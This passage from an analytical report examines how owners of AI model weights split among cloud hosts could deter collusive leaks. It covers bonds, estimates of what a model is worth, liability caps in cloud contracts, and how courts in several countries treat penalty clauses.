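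An owner can replace a model's shares in much the same way, but this achieves less. In the toy example, hosts A, B and C held 49, 61 and 73, which came from the line 37 + 12x. The owner could switch to 37 + 20x and give them 57, 77 and 97. A thief who stole A's old share and B's new one would then calculate 21 instead of 37. New shares therefore stop a thief who collects them slowly, but they don't help against a coalition that has already recovered 37, because the secret hasn't changed. The owner can't change it without changing the model, so the nearest thing to a new key is a better model that makes the stolen one less valuable.

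### Dividing the exposure among the hosts

Lin and colleagues also work out how much each member should have at stake. Let λ_m be the most that a coalition of m members could earn from a leak, counting all later periods. If every member posts the same amount, each must post at least the largest value of λ_m / m across all coalition sizes from the threshold to the whole group.

Suppose any two of three hosts could earn $2 billion from a leak. A third share adds nothing to the file, so all three together would also earn $2 billion. The gain is $1 billion per member for a pair and $667 million for a trio. Under the rule, the larger figure applies, so each host needs an exposure of $1 billion. A bigger coalition increases the requirement only if the extra member raises the gain per member. If the third host had spare processors to run the stolen model for paying customers, and this raised the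 total to $3.6 billion, each host would need an exposure of $1.2 billion.

A rich host can't make up for poorer ones by posting more, because every pair must have a combined $2 billion at stake, including the pair without the rich host. If A raised its exposure to $1.5 billion, B and C would still need $2 billion between them, and the total would rise from $3 billion to $3.5 billion.

### When nobody learns of the leak

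The theorem assumes that every leak becomes public and that the leakers then lose their place on the committee. Hosts that secretly pool their shares stay on the committee, and the owner, unaware of the collusion, gives them shares of its next model. Lin and colleagues note that a coalition able to keep leaking after a single charge would collect from every later period, even if the committee changed its keys often.

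For example, suppose the owner releases a model every year, leaking each one is worth $2 billion to the hosts, and the hosts discount future money at 8% a year. The whole series of leaks is then worth $27 billion today. The bond needed to deter them depends on how the hosts might be caught. If each leak carries its own 5% chance of losing the bond, the $40 billion bond that deters one leak also deters each of the others. But if only a confession could expose the hosts, and one confession would reveal every leak, they might face a single 5% chance of losing the bond over the whole relationship. The bond would then have to be $540 billion to offset the $27 billion gain.

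Secret use can also help the owner, because a buyer who runs the model for years gives insiders more time to talk. Lin and colleagues give a formula for leaks with a constant chance of being traced in each period of use. If that chance is 0.5% a month, and the discount rate is still 8%, the risk over three years of use deters the hosts about as much as a 15% chance of losing the bond immediately. The owner would have to hold the bond for those three years, even if the hosting contract ended sooner.

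### What one model is worth

The bond should depend on what the coalition would gain, which an owner can't observe in advance. The owner can roughly estimate this gain from the cost of replacing the model, the benefit to a buyer, the owner's own loss, and the harm to the public, but these give very different answers.

The cost of replacement is the easiest to estimate. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. backslashN (2026) writes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training.

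Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing them by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Their chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but training typically achieves only 15% to 35% of this. At 25% and $2.25 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $250 million. Their ranges for efficiency and rent put the cost between $120 million and $560 million. Newer chips would probably do the work for less. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates up to July 2026 that also put the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

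Developers spend most of a model's budget working out what to train. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company. At those ratios, a developer with a $250 million final run would spend $2.6 billion or $1.1 billion on research computing in total. Salaries are extra, and Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. A buyer that already knows how to train such a model would save little more than the cost of the final run. A newcomer would save more, but wouldn't learn from the weights how the owner produced them.

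The buyer must also pay for inference, which means running the model to produce answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a thief who used a stolen model as widely as people use the leading ones would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved in training. The argument assumes that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. Training costs have risen since GPT-4, so stolen weights save a buyer more than this scenario implies. The same paper estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year because of better methods and chips. A stolen model that lost value at this rate would keep 89% of its value each month.

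### Why buyers would pay less

A buyer won't pay more for stolen weights than they are worth over the best legal or cheaper alternative. One good alternative is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A company that can get most of a model's abilities this way will pay only for the rest.

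Openly published weights also hold down the price of stolen ones. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a blog post, reports that the open model Qwen 3.5-35B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks at $0.10 per million input tokens (word fragments), compared with $3 for Sonnet. Selected benchmarks overstate the cheaper model's performance, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer near the frontier, but the comparison still shows how little a buyer would pay for last year's weights. The post also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 50-fold in a typical year. If the value of stolen weights fell as fast, they would lose about 28% of it each month.

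The owner's next release has a similar effect. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 as its flagship after about four months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) compares frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" whose owners must make money from them before a rival or a successor makes them obsolete.

These arguments apply mainly to commercial buyers. A government that wanted a model for its own cyber operations might care little about the price per token. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. Such a government might pay far more than the cost of training, and we could not estimate how much from market figures.

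### What the owner and the public would lose

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve customers. The remaining $2 billion, or $500 million a month, came from all its products, including older models. That margin didn't cover the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch.

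Sales have grown a great deal since then. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Revenue overstates what a theft would cost, because an owner that loses customers no longer pays to serve them. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss for the same quarter. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. That left about $1.2 billion a month for everything else.

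A thief would take only part of this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or $200 million for each month of the quarter. A seller of stolen Claude answers might force further cuts of similar size, but only by selling openly enough for customers to notice. The coalition could collect its full price from a buyer who kept the model for private use, even though the owner might lose very little. If somebody posted the weights online for free, the owner would lose a great deal and the coalition would earn nothing.

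A leak could harm the public even when no money changes hands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whoever holds stolen weights may use them without any of the developer's safeguards. It found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there are no past losses from which to estimate the harm. The size of that harm matters more for deterring carelessness than for deterring a deliberate sale, where hosts compare the bond with their own profit. A host deciding whether to spend $50 million on better security will spend too little if its penalty covers only the price a thief would get, because a leak could do far more damage.

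A company's market value is a poor guide to any of these sums. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic sought $1.4 trillion from its listing. Investors were paying for future models, staff, customers, computing contracts and cash, none of which a thief gets with the weights. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Even if every current model were stolen, investors would still have most of what they were paying for, although they might value it less if they expected the next model to leak too.

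### An illustrative bond

Suppose a leaked model would earn a coalition $200 million in the first month and keep 90% of its value each month after that. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The coalition earns $200 million, then $180 million, then $162 million, and the total is $200 million / (1 − 0.9) = $2 billion. (The 90% includes the discount for waiting. Adding a separate discount of 8% a year would lower the total to about $1.9 billion.)

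As before, a 5% chance of paying means that any two hosts must together have $40 billion at stake. Under 2-of-3 sharing, each host must post $20 billion if the owner can prove the case against both, so the three bonds total $60 billion. Because the money is already posted, the 5% now depends only on the chance of detecting the leak, for instance 50%, and the chance of proving who caused it if it is detected, for instance 10%.

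The bonds tie up money that the hosts could otherwise use. If the bonds are held in government securities and the hosts keep the interest, the cost is the gap between that interest and the return their investors expect. A 4% gap on $60 billion costs $2.4 billion a year. If the bonds earned nothing, the gap might be 8%, which would cost $4.8 billion a year. The hosts would presumably pass this cost on to the owner. In both cases, a year of bonds costs more than the coalition could earn from the leak.

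An owner might still pay for the bonds if it would lose much more from a leak than the coalition would gain. But if a leak would cost the owner $20 billion and the bonds cut the chance of a leak from 10% a year to 2%, they would save $1.6 billion a year on average, which is less than even the cheaper bonds cost.

The table shows the total for all three hosts, followed by the yearly cost at 4% and 8%. It keeps the first month's value at $200 million.

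| Value kept each month | Worth of the leak | 5% chance of paying | 10% chance of paying | 20% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | $0.7 billion | $21 billion; $0.9–1.7 billion a year | $11 billion; $0.4–0.9 billion a year | $5 billion; $0.2–0.4 billion a year |
| 90% | $2 billion | $60 billion; $2.4–4.8 billion a year | $30 billion; $1.2–2.4 billion a year | $15 billion; $0.6–1.2 billion a year |
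| 95% | $4 billion | $120 billion; $4.8–9.6 billion a year | $60 billion; $2.4–4.8 billion a year | $30 billion; $1.2–2.4 billion a year |

In the middle row, doubling the chance of paying from 5% to 10% saves between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion a year. An owner should be willing to spend up to that much on better tracing or rewards for informers if they would achieve this increase. A higher rate of decay also helps, but the owner has less control over it, and the model then loses value quickly for the owner as well as for thieves.

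### Whether hosts could post it

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each reported roughly $100 billion in cash and short-term investments in autumn 2025. Any of them could have posted $20 billion, though it would have had less to spend on data centres. A host serving several owners would need a separate bond for each model, because a coalition could leak every model it held on the same day. A host with shares of five such models would need to post $100 billion.

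CoreWeave (2025), a smaller host that specialises in renting out AI chips, put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion. A $20 billion bond would tie up almost as much money as those contracts could bring in. A smaller bond would raise Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

### Future business as a bond

A host that an owner catches leaking would also lose that owner's business. The future profit from that business works like a bond that nobody has to post, and it can be large. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business.

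The host is deterred by the profit it would lose, which is much smaller than the revenue. Suppose a $121.3 billion contract runs for ten years in equal payments and earns the host a 20% margin. The profit is about $2.4 billion a year, or about $16 billion in present value at the start, using an 8% discount rate. If two hosts had such contracts, a 6% chance of losing both would be enough to deter a $2 billion sale. With five years left, the remaining profit is worth just under $10 billion to each host, and the chance would have to be 10%. With one year left, it would have to be about 45%, unless the hosts expected to renew.

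The owner could ask each host to post a bond that brings its total stake to $20 billion. The bond would be about $4 billion at the start and about $18 billion by the final year. This would cost much less than a full bond throughout, but the host would have to post the most money when it had the least reason to stay.

An owner may also need less proof to withdraw its business than to seize a bond. It can decline to renew a host's contract on suspicion alone, without having to convince a court or a smart contract. If this makes hosts more likely to lose the business than a bond, a dollar of future profit deters them more than a dollar of bond. However, the owner may have to wait for the contract to end, and it could drop an innocent host by mistake.

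The threat is also weak when computing is scarce. According to Rijo, Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss partly on $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under long-term ones. In such a market, a host that lost a long-term customer could rent the same machines to somebody else, perhaps at a higher price. It would lose little or nothing unless other owners heard of the leak and refused to do business with the host.

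An owner that dropped a host would have to replace the host's capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has already committed to buy. An owner that needed more computing might keep using a host it suspected of collusion, and a host that knew this would have less to fear from suspicion.

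## What would a host owe under today's cloud contracts?

No host is known to have posted a bond against leaking a customer's weights. If one leaked them today, it would owe whatever damages its contract allows. The standard terms of the large cloud companies allow very little. One published contract between a host and a frontier developer allows much more, but the amount depends on how the leak happened, and the developer would have to prove how it happened.

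### Direct and consequential losses

The law on contract damages still follows *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), an English case about a flour mill. The mill's crankshaft broke, and the owners sent it by carrier to an engineer as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the owners sued for their lost profit. The court decided that the carrier didn't owe them that profit, because many mills would have had a spare shaft and the carrier had no reason to know that this one didn't.

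Lawyers now divide losses into two kinds. Direct damages cover losses that follow naturally from the breach, such as the price of the shaft if the carrier had lost it. Consequential damages cover losses that arise from the victim's particular circumstances, such as the profit of an idle mill. The party at fault owes consequential damages only if both sides could reasonably have expected those losses when they made the contract.

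If a host leaks a model, the cost of investigating the leak is a direct loss. The owner's lost sales are probably a consequential loss, because they depend on the owner's dealings with its own customers. But a company that hosts a frontier model can easily foresee those lost sales, so it would probably have to pay for them unless the contract provided otherwise.

Cloud contracts usually exclude consequential losses altogether and cap the total that one side can owe. Suppose a leak costs the owner $5 billion, of which $50 million is direct losses, and the cap is $1 billion. The exclusion reduces the claim to $50 million, so the cap makes no difference. Without the exclusion, the owner could recover $1 billion.

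### The standard terms

AWS (2026) offers its standard Customer Agreement to anyone who opens an account. In it, AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to others unless the law requires it, so selling a share would clearly break the contract. But Section 9.1 excludes nearly everything the owner could claim. Neither side is liable to the other for consequential losses, for lost profits, revenue, customers or goodwill, or for "the value of your content". The last exclusion is especially damaging to an owner of weights, because the owner still has its copy after a leak and its best argument for a large direct loss is that the weights have lost value.

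Section 9.2 caps any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid for the service concerned during the previous twelve months, so the cap could depend heavily on which service that is. Newsday reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, or about $10 billion a year. But if a two-terabyte share leaked from a storage service that charged $25 per terabyte a month, the cap would be $600. A customer that spends billions presumably negotiates better terms, so the standard agreement is only a starting point for negotiation.

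A cap based on past fees is also lowest at the start of a contract. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, with reduced fees for the first two months. If that contract used the AWS formula, the cap would be less than $1.25 billion after the first month and would eventually reach $15 billion. If a host copied its share on the day it received it, and its liability arose that day, it would owe almost nothing.

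AWS's exclusions and cap don't apply to customers in the European Union if the loss results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS last revised these terms in September 2025, according to the change log for its *Customer Agreement* (2026). American customers get no such exception, only a general statement that the limits don't apply where the law forbids them. The confidentiality clause doesn't help them either, because it protects only Amazon's information. They must also take most disputes to arbitration, although they can ask a court to stop someone misusing their intellectual property.

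Microsoft's 2019 Online Subscription Agreement, still posted on its Azure site, also limits claims to direct damages of up to twelve months' fees and excludes lost profits and "loss of business information". But these limits don't apply when one side violates the other's intellectual property rights. An owner could argue that copying its weights violates those rights, and so claim its full loss from the host.

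Google Cloud's standard terms also exclude indirect and consequential losses, but set no limit on some liabilities. Even in its agreement for US federal agencies, Google disclaims every warranty that the agreement doesn't expressly give.

### A contract with a frontier developer

Most contracts between hosts and frontier developers are private. American securities rules exempt ordinary business contracts from publication unless the company substantially depends on them (capefearadvisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). The 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed before its listing include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for cloud services (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

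One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. It sets three levels of liability:

- There is no limit for wilful misconduct, gross negligence or breach of confidentiality.
- Breach of the agreed security standards has its own limit. A separate limit of this kind is called a super-cap if it is higher than the ordinary one, as it presumably is here.
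- Most other breaches come under the ordinary cap.

The published copy blacks out both amounts.

The rules on lost revenue are similar. OpenAI can claim it after wilful misconduct, gross negligence or a breach of confidentiality. If CoreWeave breaches only the security standards, it must cover other parties' claims against OpenAI but not OpenAI's own lost revenue. After a careless leak, OpenAI might therefore be unable to prove enough recoverable loss to reach even the security limit. The contract also counts damages as direct if they result from an unauthorised disclosure of customer data caused by CoreWeave's breach of confidentiality.

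A host that deliberately pooled its share would probably be liable without limit under such a contract, for both wilful misconduct and breach of confidentiality. Since New York law governs the agreement, the host might cite *Metropolitan Life v Noble Lowndes* (1994), in which the state's highest court ruled that an exception for "willful acts" didn't cover a software supplier that abandoned an unprofitable contract purely for its own economic benefit. But selling a customer's secret, even for profit, is much closer to the intentional harm that the court thought such exceptions were meant for. The exception for confidentiality would apply in any case.

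If an intruder gets in because the host neglected its security, the published text doesn't settle whether the host's liability is limited. The security limit appears to apply, but the confidentiality section also requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's information as carefully as its own most important secrets. OpenAI could argue that the same lapse broke that promise, and that its claim therefore has no limit. CoreWeave could answer that the security limit would then hardly ever apply.

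An employee's theft raises a similar problem. The agreement forbids the host from letting its staff copy or resell customer data, but employers aren't usually liable for crimes that staff commit purely for their own benefit. OpenAI would probably have a better chance of proving a breach of confidentiality than of proving that the theft was the host's own wilful misconduct.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, resolves the overlap in the host's favour. Liability for breaches of confidentiality has no cap, but section 9(c) provides that breaches of the privacy and security sections, which have a separate limit, don't count as breaches of confidentiality. The ban on selling customer data is in the security section, so read literally, the agreement would treat even a deliberate sale of a share as a security breach subject to that limit. Lost profits also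 appear to stay excluded after a breach of confidentiality, because section 9(c) lifts only the cap. A blacked-out passage in that section may change either result.

New York courts would probably not let a host rely on the liability limit after a deliberate sale. In *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992), the state's highest court held that a fire alarm company could not limit its liability for gross negligence, meaning reckless indifference to other people's rights. The same principle covers intentional wrongdoing, but it wouldn't help an owner whose host had merely been careless.

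Microsoft's newer Customer Agreement, like Meta's contract, deals with customer data and confidential information in separate clauses. An owner should therefore check which clause covers its shares before relying on an exception for confidentiality.

| Contract | Ordinary cap | If the host sells a share | If a thief exploits careless security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, American customer | Twelve months' fees for the service | Cap and exclusions apply unless the law overrides them | Cap and exclusions apply |
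| AWS, EU customer | Twelve months' fees for the service | No limit | Cap and exclusions apply unless the host was grossly negligent |
| Microsoft, 2019 terms | Twelve months' fees for the service | No limit if copying violates intellectual property rights | Cap and exclusions probably apply |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Blacked out | No limit | Security limit, unless the lapse also breached confidentiality |
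| CoreWeave with Meta | Blacked out | Security limit on a literal reading, though a court might not enforce it | Security limit |

### Proving how the leak happened

Removing the cap would not make damages large enough to deter a sale. A court awards the owner's actual loss and doesn't multiply it to make up for leaks that nobody traces. The owner can't collect the same loss twice, so two hosts that cause a $5 billion loss owe $5 billion between them. If they have a 5% chance of having to pay, their expected loss is $250 million, an eighth of the $2 billion they would earn from the sale. An owner might try to fix a larger sum in the contract as liquidated damages, though a court might not enforce it.

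The security limit weakens the deterrent further. Suppose each host's limit is $500 million, and the owner traces the leak to both hosts but can prove a deliberate sale only one time in five. Together, the hosts then pay $5 billion one time in five and at most $1 billion otherwise, an average of at most $1.8 billion. A $2 billion sale would be profitable even if the owner traced every leak.

This gives colluding hosts a reason to disguise a sale as a theft. A host could leave a known software fault unrepaired, sell its share, and later claim that an intruder must have exploited the fault. The owner would know that the host had been careless but would struggle to prove that it had sold the share.

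The agreement with OpenAI gives the owner some help in finding out what happened. CoreWeave must monitor its systems for suspicious activity, report security incidents, cooperate with OpenAI's investigation and preserve the related records. OpenAI may also test the systems by trying to break in. These terms help against outside intruders, but a host hiding its own misconduct would control most of the records. The main text gives OpenAI no general right to audit CoreWeave and doesn't require CoreWeave to carry insurance. The detailed security standards, in an exhibit that CoreWeave didn't file with the contract, may include such terms. A court in New York City would hear any lawsuit without a jury.

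Contracts can also make it hard to leave a host on suspicion alone. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity as they deliver it, whether or not Anthropic uses it. OpenAI can end its agreement with CoreWeave early if CoreWeave becomes insolvent or fails to fix a material breach. A developer with terms like these may need nearly as much evidence to stop paying a host as to sue it. Bloomberg reports, however, that either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Under its agreement with CoreWeave, Meta can restrict the host's access to Meta's data without waiting for a court if it reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has violated the agreement.

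### What one share is worth

A share would probably count as confidential information under the agreement with OpenAI, which protects anything that a party labels confidential or that the other party should reasonably understand to be confidential. A host might still argue that its share was never confidential because it looks like a list of random numbers. The owner can avoid that dispute by labelling each share confidential.

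The same agreement restricts how CoreWeave uses confidential information as well as whom it tells. Hosts that colluded to run the model through a joint computation would breach confidentiality even if they never showed each other their shares, because they would be using the shares for a forbidden purpose. However, the clause that treats certain losses as direct applies only to unauthorised disclosure, so the hosts could argue that it doesn't cover a joint computation.

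The harm to the owner from a single lost share is harder to prove. If host A in the toy example carelessly loses its 49 and the owner replaces all the shares in time, the owner loses only what it spends on replacing them and perhaps on an investigation. If a thief gets A's 49 and also steals B's 61 before the shares are replaced, the thief can reconstruct the weights, but each host can argue that its own share was harmless by itself.

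A court would normally ask whether the owner would have suffered the loss without the breach. If only A and B lost their shares, the thief needed both, so each breach counts as a cause of the leak. But if C lost its share too, any two of the three were enough, and each host could truthfully say that the weights would have leaked without its breach. Courts sometimes use a looser test in these cases, such as whether the breach was a substantial factor in the loss, but the owner would have to persuade the court to use it.

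Host A could also claim that it never expected a rival company to lose another share at about the same time. The mill owners in *Hadley v Baxendale* failed to recover their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect that loss. To avoid the same result, a model's owner could state in every hosting contract that the share is part of a model, that other hosts hold the remaining shares, and how much a leak of the whole model would cost. This would help to show that the loss was foreseeable, but it wouldn't override an exclusion of lost profits.

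### Why hosts insist on caps

Hosts have good reasons to limit their liability. A cloud company can't judge the value of all the files it stores, and usually has no right to look inside them. A customer knows what its files are worth and can encrypt them, insure them or split them among several hosts. AWS expressly makes customers responsible for protecting their content, including by encryption where appropriate. If the host had to pay for every loss, customers would have less reason to take these precautions.

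Price is another argument for limiting liability. If carelessness had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion leak, unlimited liability would cost the host an average of $5 million a year. A $600 storage fee couldn't cover that, but a contract worth $15 billion a year easily could, so the argument is much weaker for hosts of frontier models.

The average also doesn't reflect the risk of a single enormous loss. One flaw in a host's software could expose every customer's data on the same day, and ten losses of $5 billion would bankrupt most hosts. Lenders that finance data centres would presumably charge more or refuse to lend because of this risk. An owner that chose the host with the highest liability cap could also end up with a host too small to pay.

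None of this justifies capping liability for deliberate pooling, which a host can avoid simply by refusing to take part. An honest host would worry mainly about a court wrongly finding that it had sold its share. Capping liability for carelessness but not for deliberate misconduct is therefore reasonable, and the agreement with OpenAI broadly does this. The owner could go further and require a host to prove that a leak from its systems was accidental. But an honest host with poor records might then have to pay for a theft it knew nothing about, and a dishonest host could prepare false records before selling its share.

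## Would a court enforce a clause large enough to deter?

Suppose a leak would cost the owner $2 billion and the hosts have a 5% chance of having to pay for it. By Becker's rule, the penalty should be $2 billion / 0.05 = $40 billion. The owner could write that figure into the hosting contract as liquidated damages, a sum both sides agree in advance will be payable on breach. But the owner can sue only after it identifies the hosts responsible. It would then be claiming twenty times its loss from that leak, because the multiplier makes up for other leaks that nobody has traced. American and English judges refuse to enforce a fixed sum that they consider a penalty, and they would probably consider this one a penalty.

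### A rule that began with bonds

The penalty rule grew out of bonds much like those a host might post. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi*, a UK Supreme Court decision, Lords Neuberger and Sumption (2015) trace the rule to the sixteenth century. A builder, for example, might sign a bond promising to pay £1,000 unless he finished a house on time. If he finished late, the holder could demand the whole £1,000 without proving any loss, and the ordinary courts enforced the bond as written. The Court of Chancery, which could soften harsh results, began limiting the holder to the actual loss plus interest and costs. By the end of the eighteenth century, the ordinary courts did the same.

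American law still has a version of this rule. Under section 356(2) of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that American courts often follow, a penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss. If two hosts had signed bonds for $40 billion and the leak cost $2 billion, the owner could collect only $2 billion. Under section 356(1), which covers damages clauses in general, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted the official comment on this section, under which the parties "are not free to provide a penalty".

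Under section 356, the relevant difficulty is proving how much the owner lost. The reason for multiplying by twenty is the difficulty of proving who caused the leak, which isn't part of the test. An owner could argue that its expected loss includes other leaks by the same hosts that it will never trace, but a court would be reluctant to charge a host for unproven leaks.

Judge Posner's opinion in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co* (1985) shows how strictly some American courts apply the rule. Lake River bought an $89,000 machine to bag an abrasive powder for Carborundum, which guaranteed to send 22,500 tons over three years. Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, and under the contract it owed $241,000 for the rest. The court refused to enforce this because the formula did not subtract the costs Lake River saved by not doing the work. If Carborundum had pulled out just after Lake River bought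 the machine, Lake River would have gained $444,000, about four times the $107,000 it had expected to earn. The $40 billion clause is too large by a factor of twenty. The decision applied the law of Illinois, where courts treat doubtful clauses as penalties.

New York law, which governs CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, might be no more favourable to such a clause. In *Trustees of Columbia University v D'Agostino Supermarkets* (2020), the state's highest court refused to let the university collect about $1 million from a former tenant that had missed instalments on a settlement of about $260,000, although both were experienced commercial parties.

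### The British test

British courts have more freedom to enforce a clause meant to deter. In *Cavendish*, the Supreme Court asked whether the clause imposes a burden on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the contract performed. Neuberger and Sumption say that a clause isn't a penalty merely because it aims to deter, and that the innocent party's interest can extend beyond compensation. DiMatteo (2018), in *An Examination of Judicial Reasoning*, calls the decision an assault on the penalty rule.

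In the main precedent, from 1915, Dunlop made its dealers promise to pay £5 for every tyre they sold below the list price, even if the discount was one shilling, a hundredth of that sum. Dunlop lost nothing directly on such a sale, but the court upheld the charge because widespread undercutting would have damaged its network of dealers. More recently, the Supreme Court upheld a charge on motorists who overstayed in a car park. According to Blackstone Chambers, it did so because the operator had a legitimate interest beyond recovering a loss.

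A model's owner could make a similar argument, because it can't recall a leaked file and one dishonest host defeats the purpose of splitting the weights. A British court would also start from a strong presumption that well-advised companies of similar bargaining power can judge for themselves what is legitimate.

But Neuberger and Sumption add that nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side, and that in an ordinary damages clause the interest rarely goes beyond compensation. Dunlop's £5 protected its own business against harm from undercutting. $38 billion of the owner's $40 billion corresponds to no harm from the leak before the court. A clause for two or three times the provable loss might survive in Britain, but one for twenty times the loss probably wouldn't. Other common-law countries have split over the British test. New Zealand's Supreme Court adopted a similar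 one in 2020, while Singapore's highest court rejected it that year in *Denka Advantech v Seraya Energy* and kept comparing the agreed sum with the expected loss.

In these countries, a court can strike out the whole clause if the owner asks for too much. The owner then has to prove its loss in the usual way, subject to any caps and exclusions in the contract. *Enforcement of Penalty Clauses in Civil and Common Law* reports the criticism that this leaves the parties in the worst position, since a court can't enforce the clause at a lower figure.

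### Countries where a court can reduce the sum

French courts can reduce a penalty that is "manifestly excessive", even if neither side asks, and the parties can't contract out of this, under article 1231-5 of the civil code (in the French Ministry of Justice's English translation). Judges gained this power through laws of 1975 and 1985. France's highest civil court had denied it to them since 1866, as the University of Texas School of Law explains. The CISG Advisory Council, a group of experts on international sales law, describes several sets of model rules that also uphold agreed sums but let courts reduce excessive ones. A French court would probably cut the $40 billion heavily, though not necessarily all the way to $2 billion.

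Germany looks more promising for an owner. Under section 343 of the German Civil Code (*Title 4. Earnest, contractual penalty*), a court can reduce a disproportionate penalty, and must consider every legitimate interest of the party owed the money, including non-financial interests. But *§ 348 HGB*, in the Commercial Code (Handelsgesetzbuch), bars that reduction when a merchant promised the penalty in the course of business. A hosting company would count as a merchant.

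The exception has limits. In one case, a retail group had promised a designer 15,000 marks for each children's warming cushion it sold outside an agreed period, then sold 7,000 leftover cushions too early. The designer's company calculated a penalty of €53.68 million, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2008) ruled that the group owed at most €200,000, or less than €29 a cushion. Rieble (2009), in *"Kinderwärmekissen" und Vertragsstrafendogmatik*, objects that the judges used the general duty of good faith to create a power of reduction that the commercial code rules out. A host facing a $40 billion claim would cite this ruling.

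German courts are harsher on standard terms. The BGH's *Vertrag zwischen dem Herausgeber eines Gutscheinblocks und Gaststättenbetreibern als Gutscheinanbietern* (2017) concerned a book of restaurant vouchers whose publisher charged restaurants €2,500 for any deliberate breach. The court accepted that the publisher needed a substantial penalty, because its business depended on restaurants honouring the vouchers. But the €2,500 applied even to a restaurant that offered seven main courses instead of eight. A flat sum in standard terms has to be reasonable even for the mildest typical breach, so the clause was void, and the court refused to reduce the sum to a valid amount. An owner that wants to benefit from German law should therefore negotiate the penalty separately with each host.

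### Writing a clause that could survive

The safest figure in any of these countries is an honest estimate of the owner's loss. This can still deter a sale if the owner would lose much more than the hosts would gain. If the hosts would gain $2 billion, Becker's rule requires the chance that they pay to be 100% if the owner loses $2 billion, 40% if it loses $5 billion and 10% if it loses $20 billion. An enforceable clause therefore deters the secret sale of a very valuable model better than the sale of an ordinary one, provided the owner can trace the sale.

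An owner also has good reason to fix the sum in advance, because a court would struggle to calculate the loss afterwards. A secret buyer's use of the model leaves no sales figures, and stolen weights have no market price. Under both the Restatement and Illinois law, this difficulty is a reason to accept an estimate. Before signing, the owner should record how it reached the figure, because the court will ask whether the estimate was reasonable at that time.

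A clause that sets the same sum for every breach would be harder to enforce. Posner treats such a clause as a sign that nobody tried to estimate the damage, and British and German courts are suspicious of it too. A hosting contract could instead charge $1 million for reporting an incident late, $50 million for losing a share that the owner later replaces, and $5 billion, split among the colluders, for proven involvement in rebuilding the weights.

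The sum should probably fall as the model ages. If the expected loss starts at $2 billion and shrinks by 10% a month, a leak after a year costs about $565 million, and a clause that still set the sum at $2 billion would resemble Lake River's formula. A host could copy its share early and sell it late, so the contract should base the sum on the date of copying, though the owner may be unable to prove that date.

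### Whether courts should enforce larger sums

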